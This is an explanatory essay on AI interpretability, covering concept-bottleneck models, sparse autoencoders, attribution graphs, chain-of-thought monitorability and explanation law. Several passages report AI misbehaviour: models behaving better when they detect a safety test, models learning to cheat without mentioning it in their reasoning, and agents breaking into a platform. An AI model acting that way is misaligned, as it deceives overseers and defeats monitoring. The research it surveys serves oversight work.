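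The instruction-following version of Steerling is further behind. It averages 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9 for LLaMA2, 37.4 for DeepSeek, 51.7 for OLMo 2 and 54.7 for LLaDA. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive for the computing power used, but someone choosing a model for everyday work would have little reason to pick Steerling for its answers alone.

### Checks from outside, and use

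Guide Labs made all the measurements of Steerling reported here, and there seem to be no independent evaluations yet. The base model's weights are public, so outsiders could run some of these evaluations fairly easily. They could remove the known concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual one at a time and measure how much each contributes to performance. They could also test for leakage by rounding the known concepts' activations to yes or no.

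A harder but more revealing test would be to train a small version of Steerling on shuffled concept labels, as Tapli and colleagues did with image models. If it predicted text just as well and its concepts still accounted for a large share of its predictions, a high share would not be evidence that the concepts were meaningful.

There is also little evidence of practical use. In February, Guide Labs promised case studies on deployment. The technical report mentions Clarity, a product that serves Steerling to users, but it doesn't name a customer or describe a decision anyone made using the model's explanations.

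## How developers of frontier models explain them instead

Developers explain the leading commercial language models by examining a finished model's internal activity with separate tools and by reading the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known tool for examining internal activity is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on activations recorded from the first. It takes a list of numbers *x* from one point in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and converts it into strengths for the features in a large dictionary. Nearly all the strengths are zero. It then uses the remaining features to build an approximation of the original list, $\hat{x}$. One common version minimises

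$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the approximation is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose *x* is two numbers, (3.1, 3.9), and the dictionary has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two together rebuild *x* exactly. The third, at strength 4.98, gives about (2.99, 3.98), with a squared error of about 0.02. If each active feature adds a penalty of λ = 0.1, the exact version has a loss of 0.20 and the approximate one 0.12, so training favours the single feature. The dictionary has more features than *x* has numbers, which is how the method is meant to undo superposition. The method also discards whatever the chosen features can't rebuild.

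Nothing in this formula refers to meaning. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards by reading passages that activate it, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the names against. Average readability scores can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case where most of the dictionary consists of features for particular word pairs, while a few unreadable features contribute nearly all of its output. This dictionary would score very well if every feature counted equally, so they recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active.

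### Tracing one output with an attribution graph

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. To find that out, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A transcoder reads the input to a feedforward block and reproduces the block's output, so its features can stand in for the block's neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is trained with a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty. In their version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the feedforward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

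Replacing the neurons with these features produces a "replacement model". In the 18-layer model on which the researchers developed the method, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence. Half is too low for the replacement to stand in for the original on its own, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms to make up for whatever the features miss, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The outputs then match exactly, but only because the error terms fill the gap, just as Steerling's residual ensures that its parts add up.

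With these parts fixed, features affect one another linearly. As an invented example, suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 2.0 and its weight on a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, so it contributes 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and everything else adds 0.1, the total input to "say Austin" is 2.3. An attribution graph draws each feature as a node and each contribution as an edge. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

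Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed with "Austin". The graph showed the model working out the answer in steps rather than only recalling it from a similar sentence: features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct shortcut also contributed to the answer.

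They then suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, which weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer, so this is good evidence that the Texas step exists.

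The method also showed that when the model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing these features at the line break changed the probable last word of the second line, but suppressing them at other positions had no effect. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

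These examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a figure they call hard to quantify precisely. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also have a large gap. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. A developer who needs an explanation for a particular output therefore can't count on getting one.

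### Google DeepMind's test

By 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were useful for a task that people outside the field would care about. Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting requests with harmful intent, including those disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

They compared two kinds of detector for harmful requests on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. One was a linear probe, which learned a weighted sum of the model's raw activations. The other could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. Both were trained on 4,046 examples. The hardest test had 3,850 examples from different datasets, with disguises the detectors hadn't seen and harmless requests that looked harmful. The team expected the feature-based detector to do better on this test, because a detector limited to a few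 meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

Detectors built from the autoencoder's features did worse than the linear probe, which had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the new kinds of request. A detector with one feature couldn't fit its training data. One with about 20 features could, and it did well on similar examples but distinctly worse on the new kinds of request. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

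Part of the problem was information lost in reconstruction. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on the new requests than one trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with the improved autoencoder. On familiar data, the difference was tiny. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had failed to find the concept of harmful intent or the model has no such single concept.

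The autoencoder did help them find a flaw in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this probably improved the linear probe as well, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the autoencoder. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also uncover accidental patterns and poor-quality data.

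Some evidence favours sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues mention that Anthropic researchers found feature-based detectors slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. Autoencoders can also reveal patterns that nobody thought to label, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is supposed to detect. The DeepMind team kept sparse autoencoders for exploration but made research on improving them a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

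### Judging methods by their use

In November 2025, the same team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Instead, its researchers would choose a measurable task connected to a safety goal and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. They would develop more complex methods only if those failed.

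Nanda (2025), the team's leader, illustrated this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may behave well in a safety test because it has detected signs of testing. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with recognising tests and reran the evaluation. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind team's proposal, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to 8 per cent.

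A company that relied on the first figure when deciding whether to release its model would overestimate the model's safety. The result is evidence that internal analysis can correct a safety test, but it doesn't show that the analysis changed what a company released. The analysis also didn't require anyone to trace a circuit. One difficulty with the general approach, according to the review, is that researchers may not notice when a measurable task stops tracking the safety goal it stands for.

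### Words a model could say

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a more ambitious study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for internal activity that a model could put into words. A Jacobian is a table of rates showing how much each output would change in response to a small change in each internal number. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the researchers average these effects over many contexts to find which concepts that activity could lead the model to express.

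Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), calls the resulting collection of patterns the J-space. Each pattern is linked to a word but can be active without the model writing that word. In the Dallas example, the pattern for "Texas" would presumably be active even though "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

This resembles Steerling's named concepts, but the names come from the model's own vocabulary, and nobody had to label a trillion tokens. The patterns also lie in a band of middle layers (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*), while Steerling's concepts come from its last layer, so the patterns may reveal intermediate steps that a list of final topics would miss. The neuroscientists' questions influenced Anthropic's paper before it was finished, so it has had some outside scrutiny, though that is different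 from another team repeating the experiments.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space is a small, privileged part of the model's activity and that most processing happens outside it. If they are right, even someone who used the lens to read the J-space perfectly would miss most of the computation.

### Why models write out their reasoning

A chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, is much easier to read than any of this. Developers introduced it to improve performance. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100 in the largest models, which limits how many steps it can take before producing a token. Writing an intermediate result gives it more steps, because it can read the result back and continue.

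For a long problem, the model's written reasoning works a little like a concept bottleneck, since some results have to pass through it. For a short one, such as 36 + 59, the model can compute the answer entirely within its layers, and its written explanation need not match that computation. Attention also lets later tokens draw on internal activity from earlier ones, so information can always bypass the text.

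How readable this reasoning text stays depends partly on training. Developers improve reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The developer decides what to show the grader. If the grader scores only the answer, training doesn't directly reward reasoning that looks good. If it also penalises mentions of cheating, the model can improve its score by cheating without mentioning it.

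The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, recommend not showing the model's reasoning to automated graders. OpenAI had earlier found that it had accidentally shown this reasoning to some graders in training that affected released models. In a notice reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, the company said the amount was limited and that it had found no clear evidence of harm to monitoring. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the safety group Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

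Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader doesn't isolate it completely, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. Training that changes how the model writes one can also change how it writes the other.

### Does the reasoning match the computation?

Early experiments tested faithfulness with planted hints. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a note suggesting that the answer is C. If the model switches to C but its reasoning doesn't mention the note, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that reasoning models often left out such hints. The test closely resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's erasure test, though it can only detect influences that a researcher thought to plant.

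More recent work usually sets a weaker standard than faithfulness. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor, which may be another AI model, can predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour. A chain of thought that mentions a plan to cheat would help a monitor even if it described the rest of the computation badly. In that study, models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully at the scales then in use.

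Another measure, controllability, is how often a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning. In one task, the model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request would probably also have trouble disguising it.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported results from this test in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The study covered more than 13 models and over 14,000 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Scores ranged from 0.1 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most below 10 per cent. The same models scored from 37.8 to 69.3 per cent when the instructions applied to their final answers. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2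 used it, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used it four more times.

These results were encouraging, but low controllability doesn't show that a chain of thought is complete. A model that can't keep a word out of its chain of thought on request could still leave out much of what led to its answer.

Within months, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that monitorability had decreased relative to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company says that preserving monitorability remains a core goal, but that developers also need ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on its chain of thought.

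In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which looked for causes. They measured controllability and how well models reason without writing anything. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at unwritten reasoning, as were models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning could raise controllability, whereas the March study had found that one form of it sharply lowered it. Neither measure is a perfect substitute for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

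### Why companies adopted these methods

Developers probably use these two approaches mainly because neither requires a new base model. A company can train a transcoder on a model it already has, and if the results are disappointing, the model still works as before. Training a transcoder can be expensive, but the company can then use it on many prompts. Outsiders can also apply the method to existing models with the library Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Building a sparse transformer, by contrast, means training a new model at far greater cost.

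A company that redesigns its model to be easier to interpret has to commit before it knows how useful the explanations will be, whereas it can try a tool on an existing model first. Lost performance can't be the only reason developers favor such tools, because softmax linear units, a redesign with an uncertain benefit, barely reduced performance.

Chains of thought were an even easier choice because companies already wanted them for better answers. Keeping them readable has drawbacks, though. A developer that hides reasoning from graders gives up one way of training out reasoning it dislikes. OpenAI also describes a "monitorability tax": a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power per answer. A company can decide how much of this tax to accept without starting over.

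OpenAI also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and monitors all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Chains of thought helped outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, said that losing them "would have greatly undermined our investigation", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* (2026) reports. Attribution graphs could hardly have replaced those thousands of pages of readable text, because they explain about a quarter of prompts and take considerable work by hand.

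But if companies adopted written reasoning because it improved performance, they could abandon it for a method that performs better. A model can also gain extra steps by passing its internal numbers through its layers again without first turning them into words. The Information reported in September that OpenAI had used such a technique, called recurrent depth, in developing Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" but, according to Gizmodo, did not deny it. Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture.

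Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that Pachocki has said OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. The company also wrote in Astra's system card, the document that describes the model's safety tests, that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit". Gizmodo points out that OpenAI didn't explain how it would define that limit.

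## What separates the narrow cases from the general-purpose ones

In most of the narrow cases, the interpretable design lost little or no accuracy. Still, no leading developer builds a general-purpose system that way. The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | Inputs | What it predicts | Source of the concepts | Readable part | Cost | Who asks for explanations | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
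| Pneumonia: additive model | Named facts about a patient | Risk of death | Columns of the hospital record | Every curve and the total | None against tree ensembles, perhaps a little against a neural network | Doctors checking the model before use | No documented hospital use; insurers use simpler versions |
| Reoffending: rule list | Age, sex and criminal record | A new charge within two years | Columns of the court record | The whole rule list | None in yes-or-no accuracy | Defendants, lawyers and judges | COMPAS stayed in use |
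| Credit: scorecard | Entries in a credit file | Risk of default | Columns of the credit file | The points for each entry | Little or none in FICO's contest | Refused applicants, backed by law | In commercial use |
| Images: concept bottleneck | Pixels | A grade or a species | Experts' lists, or another AI model | The step from concepts to label | None on knees; 2 to 7 points more errors on birds | Doctors, in principle | Research |
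| Redesigned transformers | Tokens | The next token | Researchers name the parts afterwards | Some neurons, circuits and weights | Almost none for SoLU; 100 to 1,000 times the computing power for sparse weights | Researchers | Research |
| Steerling-8B | Tokens | Hidden tokens in any text | A language model's list of 33,732 | Each concept's share of a token's score | 4 per cent of parameters; effect on ability unmeasured at full size | Users the company hopes to attract | The company's own product; no named customer |
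| Leading commercial models | Tokens, often images too | The next token | Researchers name features afterwards | Nothing by design; written reasoning helps | None to the base model | Developers and safety researchers | Standard practice |

Different people ask for explanations in the narrow and general-purpose cases. A refused applicant or a defendant wants one decision explained, while a developer of a general-purpose model wants to know how it behaves across many tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly lists regulators, auditors and affected people as the audience for interpretable models, and researchers as the audience for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. It calls mechanistic interpretability "not yet a compliance instrument".

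### Three technical explanations

One possible reason for the gap is that general-purpose models take in raw data instead of named columns. Named columns do help, since a person can follow the model from input to output in all three cases that have them, but can read only the last step in the image classifiers. But this didn't reduce accuracy on knee X-rays.

Raw inputs explain the gap even less well for text. Unlike a pixel, a word such as "bankruptcy" means something on its own, so a language model starts with more readable inputs than an image classifier. People can also build readable models for text when the task is narrow. One practitioner interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) used decision trees to sort texts into categories. Raw inputs explain why part of a model becomes opaque, but not most of the difference between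 a scorecard and a chatbot.

Another possible reason is that nobody has a complete list of the concepts a general-purpose model needs. Doctors already had a list of ten signs for grading knee arthritis. Guide Labs' list for general text is over 3,000 times longer, and Steerling still needs 101,196 unnamed concepts and a residual. This is a serious obstacle for concept models, but OpenAI's sparse transformers use no such list and also became hard to keep readable as they grew.

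The explanation that fits the most cases is that the behaviour is too complex for a short description. This can happen on a narrow task too. The Florida rule list has three rules and the pneumonia model has 56 terms, but the hospital readmission model has 4,456 terms, which is too many to read even though each column has a name and the model predicts only one thing. A description of a general-purpose model would have to cover every behaviour, including those nobody has thought to test.

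Counting the explained parts of a model can make this problem look smaller than it is. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the zeros in a sparse model as trivially interpretable, so a large fraction of its parameters have an explanation. But if 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, 99.9% of the weights would count as explained even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights.

### A theorem about complete explanations

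Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, turn the argument about complexity into a theorem. They prove that an AI system and its explanation can't meet all four of these conditions:

1. The system works in a complex environment.
2. The system performs well.
3. People can understand the explanation.
4. The explanation is completely faithful.

The fourth condition requires that a fixed program be able to use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. The third condition is hard to define mathematically, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness instead. A short explanation can still be confusing, but people can't read and remember an extremely long one.

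To measure the complexity of the environment, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the right answer from a given prompt. The theorem is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log Q(Y\mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L|e_X| + 2\log(L|e_X|+1)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y\mid X)\big] + c$$

Here *X* is a prompt, *Y* is the right answer, and *Q*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability the AI gives to that answer, so the first term is the average loss over whole answers. The explanation of how the AI responds to *X* is $e_X$, its length in characters is $|e_X|$, and *L* is the largest number of bits needed to store a character. *C*(*Y* | *X*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *Y* given *X*, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI.

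Someone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities and use them to compress the right answer. An answer that the AI gives a probability of one in eight, for example, takes three bits. The explanation and these bits are enough to reproduce the answer, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

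Suppose the shortest program for an answer is 10,000 bits long and the AI's loss on that answer is 500 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation needs at least about 9,470 bits, or 1,350 characters at seven bits each, which is only a long paragraph. A program can always print the answer directly, so the answer's Kolmogorov complexity can't be much greater than its length. For a single answer, then, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, which is a much weaker limit than the paper's conclusion suggests.

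The theorem is more restrictive when an explanation must cover the whole system. Suppose a million factual questions form one long prompt, and each answer contains 20 bits of information that nobody could work out from the questions or the other answers. If the AI's loss is 2 bits per answer, the explanation must supply the other 18, for a total of 18 million bits. That is about 2.6 million characters, roughly the length of five novels. A complete explanation of a well-informed chatbot therefore has to contain most of the factual information stored in the chatbot.

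Randomness in outcomes doesn't rule out a short explanation. If nobody can predict which defendants will reoffend, the list of outcomes is complex, but the AI's loss is also high, and the complexity and the loss roughly cancel. This is one way to explain why three rules can fully describe a competitive model of reoffending, while no comparable description exists for a chatbot.

The theorem applies to any AI that runs on a computer, and it covers explanations of internal activity if that activity counts as part of the output. A long but repetitive explanation is still subject to the limit, because a short program could generate it. But the theorem doesn't prove that any real environment is complex enough. Suzuki and Wang treat the complexity of language as a hypothesis, supported by the failure of simpler programs to write good text, and say that nobody can realistically calculate it. They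 also ignore how long a program takes to run.

The theorem allows several kinds of explanation. A developer can explain only the part of a system's behaviour that matters for a particular use, as with Steerling's final step. A company can use a simpler model and accept worse performance. An explanation might also be short and almost completely faithful, since the theorem sets no limit on explanations that are, say, 95 per cent accurate. Suzuki and Wang leave that question to future work.

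### Why sparse weights cost more than concepts

OpenAI's sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of ordinary models of similar ability, while Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty for Steerling's concepts as a small, fixed offset. These results are compatible because the two designs make different parts of a model readable. Sparse training simplifies connections throughout the network, whereas Steerling adds a readable layer between an ordinary transformer and its output, leaving the transformer's 32 layers as opaque as before.

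If an ordinary model costs $10 million to train, a sparse model of the same ability would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Steerling's concept module adds about 4 per cent to the number of parameters, which would add roughly $400,000 if the cost rose in proportion. The $400,000 leaves out any loss of ability. Madsen and colleagues expect the module to make up less than 1 per cent of a frontier model, but this assumes that a much more capable model wouldn't need many more concepts.

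The designs also provide different kinds of explanation. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI could predict a sparse model's mistakes from its circuit, whereas Steerling's concepts describe an output's topic and tone but not the reasoning behind it.

A readable layer near the output doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct a model's mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study that used Steerling-8B, concludes that mechanistic methods couldn't correct a language model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect. The study's account of Steerling warrants some caution because it describes the model's concepts as a medical collection, when Guide Labs took them from web text, code, mathematics and academic writing.

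Changes that require less compute, such as softmax linear units and sparser attention, left much of the network hard to interpret. So far, nobody has shown how to make all the layers of a large model interpretable with little added compute.

### When a general-purpose model does a narrow task

A police force could use a chatbot for the narrow task of rating the risk in each incident report, but the model would still be general-purpose. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that safety rules should depend on the underlying model, because packaging it as a tool for one task doesn't remove its general-purpose properties. Their paper is a preprint that hasn't yet been peer-reviewed, and it reports no new experiments.

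They say that building a narrow tool forces developers to define the task, inspect the training data and measure errors against known answers. That work makes the tool easier to explain. Developers can vary each input to see how much it affects the output, or choose an interpretable design from the start. An organisation can apply a general-purpose model to a new task just by writing a prompt, so it can skip all of this. The organisation also can't see the internal activity of a commercial model that it uses over the internet.

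The chatbot can still write a fluent justification for every rating. Relins and Birks worry that an officer couldn't tell whether the justification reflects how the model reached its rating. The officer may have to repeat a long analysis to check it properly, which removes much of the benefit of using the chatbot.

Relins and Birks go too far in calling general-purpose models fundamentally beyond the reach of earlier explanation techniques. If a chatbot scores each report from 1 to 10, the police can remove a sentence from a report to see whether the score changes, and measure how often the chatbot's ratings match decisions by experienced officers. These tests are harder to apply to open-ended summaries, where their argument is stronger. Building a narrow tool also doesn't guarantee a public explanation, as COMPAS shows.

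They recommend that agencies use a narrow tool whenever they have the data and expertise to build one, and record their reasons when they don't. They also want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks. Preferring narrow tools is sensible even for someone who rejects the pause, because it would keep many decisions among the cases in the table where readable models already work well.

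### What practitioners say

In two small studies, researchers asked people why they use explanation methods. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 people and interviewed 15 who work with language-processing systems between December 2023 and September 2024. The paper's participant list includes ten people from industry, although another passage gives the number as nine.

All 15 participants used SHAP, a similar method called LIME, or both. Eleven said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Explainability was a main requirement for seven and an additional feature for five. The other three said their projects hadn't considered it.

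Participants commonly reported that models designed to be explainable perform worse. They considered this a particular problem in medicine and law, where users need both performance and explanations. These are impressions from a few people's work, not controlled comparisons. Most of the projects they described involved classification, and they found their usual methods impractical for large language models. The study is therefore better evidence about companies that explain smaller language models than about chatbot developers.

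In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About two-thirds worked in universities and nine in industry. Thirty-four had used post-hoc methods, and nine of those had also used interpretable models. The remaining nine had used only interpretable models.

| Answer | Used post-hoc methods (34 people) | Used only interpretable models (9 people) |
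|---|---|---|
| Wanted to find patterns in data | 20 | 8 |
| Wanted to increase trust | 20 | 7 |
| Wanted to debug or improve a model | 18 | 5 |
| Wanted to comply with regulations | 3 | 1 |
| Chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented | 18 | 5 |
| Chose a method because of rigorous research | 10 | 6 |
| Didn't know how to check explanation quality | 15 | 3 |
| Said the method helped significantly | 15 | 7 |

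The people who used only interpretable models were happier with the results, but there were only nine of them, and they may have had problems that suited such models. None of them used a quantitative measure to check their explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest this is because interpretable models are faithful by construction, but concept leakage shows that faithfulness can't be assumed. Of the 34 people who used post-hoc methods, eight assumed their explanations were correct or didn't know whether they were.

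### Reasons people have given

Debugging is one of the best-documented reasons for explaining models. More than half of the people in the survey gave it as a goal, and so did several interviewees. Post-hoc methods suit debugging because a developer wants to find out what is wrong with the existing model, not train a different one. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents serves a similar purpose.

In the survey, the most common reason for choosing a method was easy implementation or good documentation, ahead of popularity and rigorous research. A developer can download a SHAP library and use it the same day. An additive model may be just as easy to set up for tabular data, but no equally simple option exists for a chatbot.

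There is some direct evidence that customers in narrow settings want explainability. One of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees, a data scientist at a consultancy, said explanations reassure clients who are afraid to use opaque models. Another described a medical project that required explainability. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) suggest that most people would hesitate to trust a diagnostic tool that erred 2 per cent of the time and gave no explanations, even if the alternative were a doctor who gave explanations but erred 15 per cent of the time. The example is hypothetical, and they give no evidence for the prediction.

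Demand for faithful explanations seems weaker for chatbots. People use chatbots widely without them, and Steerling, which offers more explanation than its competitors, has no publicly named customer. One possible reason is that chatbots already give justifications that sound convincing. If those satisfy customers, a company has less to gain from offering faithful ones. This is an inference from how people use the products, and neither study tested it.

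Legal pressure is clearest in lending, where American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. Only four of the 43 people in the survey named compliance as a goal, but most respondents were academics, so the survey probably understates how much compliance matters to banks.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act treats decisions about people differently from general-purpose models. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses under the Act include credit scoring and some tools that assess the risk of reoffending.

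The organisation that used the system has to explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to use an interpretable model. This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so someone refused credit may still have to rely on data-protection law, as the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case did.

Developers of general-purpose models don't have to explain individual outputs, but they must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risks, they must also test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

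A bank that uses a chatbot to decide who gets a loan owes the applicant an explanation, even though it may not be able to examine the model. The developer has to supply documentation, but that won't show why the model rejected a particular applicant.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

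Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. If the amendment didn't change that date, the right may already apply, even though the rules that define high-risk systems don't yet. A court might have to decide whether people can use the right before those rules do.

Ramachandram and colleagues say that few regulations define a sufficient explanation or specify how to evaluate one. Industry participants in the interview study had trouble working out what the Act would require of them. For now, the Act gives companies a reason to prepare explanations of particular decisions, but little reason to redesign a general-purpose model.

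### Reasons inferred from companies' behaviour

Companies' existing investment in hardware probably discourages them from building sparse models, because scattered weights run slowly on today's AI chips. A company that switched to sparse models would lose much of the value of its chips and software. The slowdown is well established, but its effect on companies' decisions is inferred.

Money already spent on training is a weaker explanation, because leading developers regularly train new models and could change the design each time. Hardware doesn't explain why they haven't added a concept module like Steerling's, because that module works with an ordinary dense transformer. Developers may doubt that the module's explanations are useful enough, or may not want to risk any loss of performance.

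Competition on capability plausibly explains that caution. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic expected companies to reject the first version of softmax linear units because of its effect on performance, though this was the researchers' prediction, not a statement of company policy. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This suggests that greater capability can outweigh some loss of readability, at least within limits the company considers acceptable. Madsen and colleagues also say that developers accept opacity in exchange for progress, but they don't quote any developer saying so, and their company sells an alternative.

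The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy in court, and the makers of COMPAS have kept their formula private. For general-purpose models, Relins and Birks say that vendors have strong incentives to hide internal details, and cite a 2023 study that found very little disclosure of them. That finding is evidence that vendors keep these details secret, but not of why they do. Secrecy also explains why a company withholds its model better than why the model is hard to read, since a company could build a readable model, use the explanations internally and publish none of them.

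## What the gap implies for explanation research and its evaluation

Companies have little commercial or legal reason to redesign their general-purpose models to be interpretable. Researchers can try to give them such a reason, or explain the existing models as well as they can.

The main reason to build interpretability into training is that people can then read part of the model itself instead of an imitation of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models wherever they are feasible, but say that many modern systems, including large language models, have no known interpretable design. That claim is slightly too strong now that Steerling exists, though most of Steerling is still opaque. The main objection to building interpretability into training is the risk that a team could spend years on a readable model and find it too weak for anyone to use.

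Better post-hoc tools would help with the models people already use. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that repairing one faulty component could take fewer resources than retraining a model and be less likely to break something else, though they say such repairs aren't fully practical yet. The objection is that researchers already invent tools faster than anyone can check them. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, the 34 users of post-hoc methods named 40 different methods.

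### Foundations before new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what explanations are for. They want researchers to say what they are explaining and to whom, which properties the explanation needs, how to test for those properties, and how someone will use the result.

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who receives it. A lender may correctly tell an applicant that its model would have approved her if she were ten years younger, but she can't act on that. A heat map may correctly mark a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found without helping her decide what to do about it.

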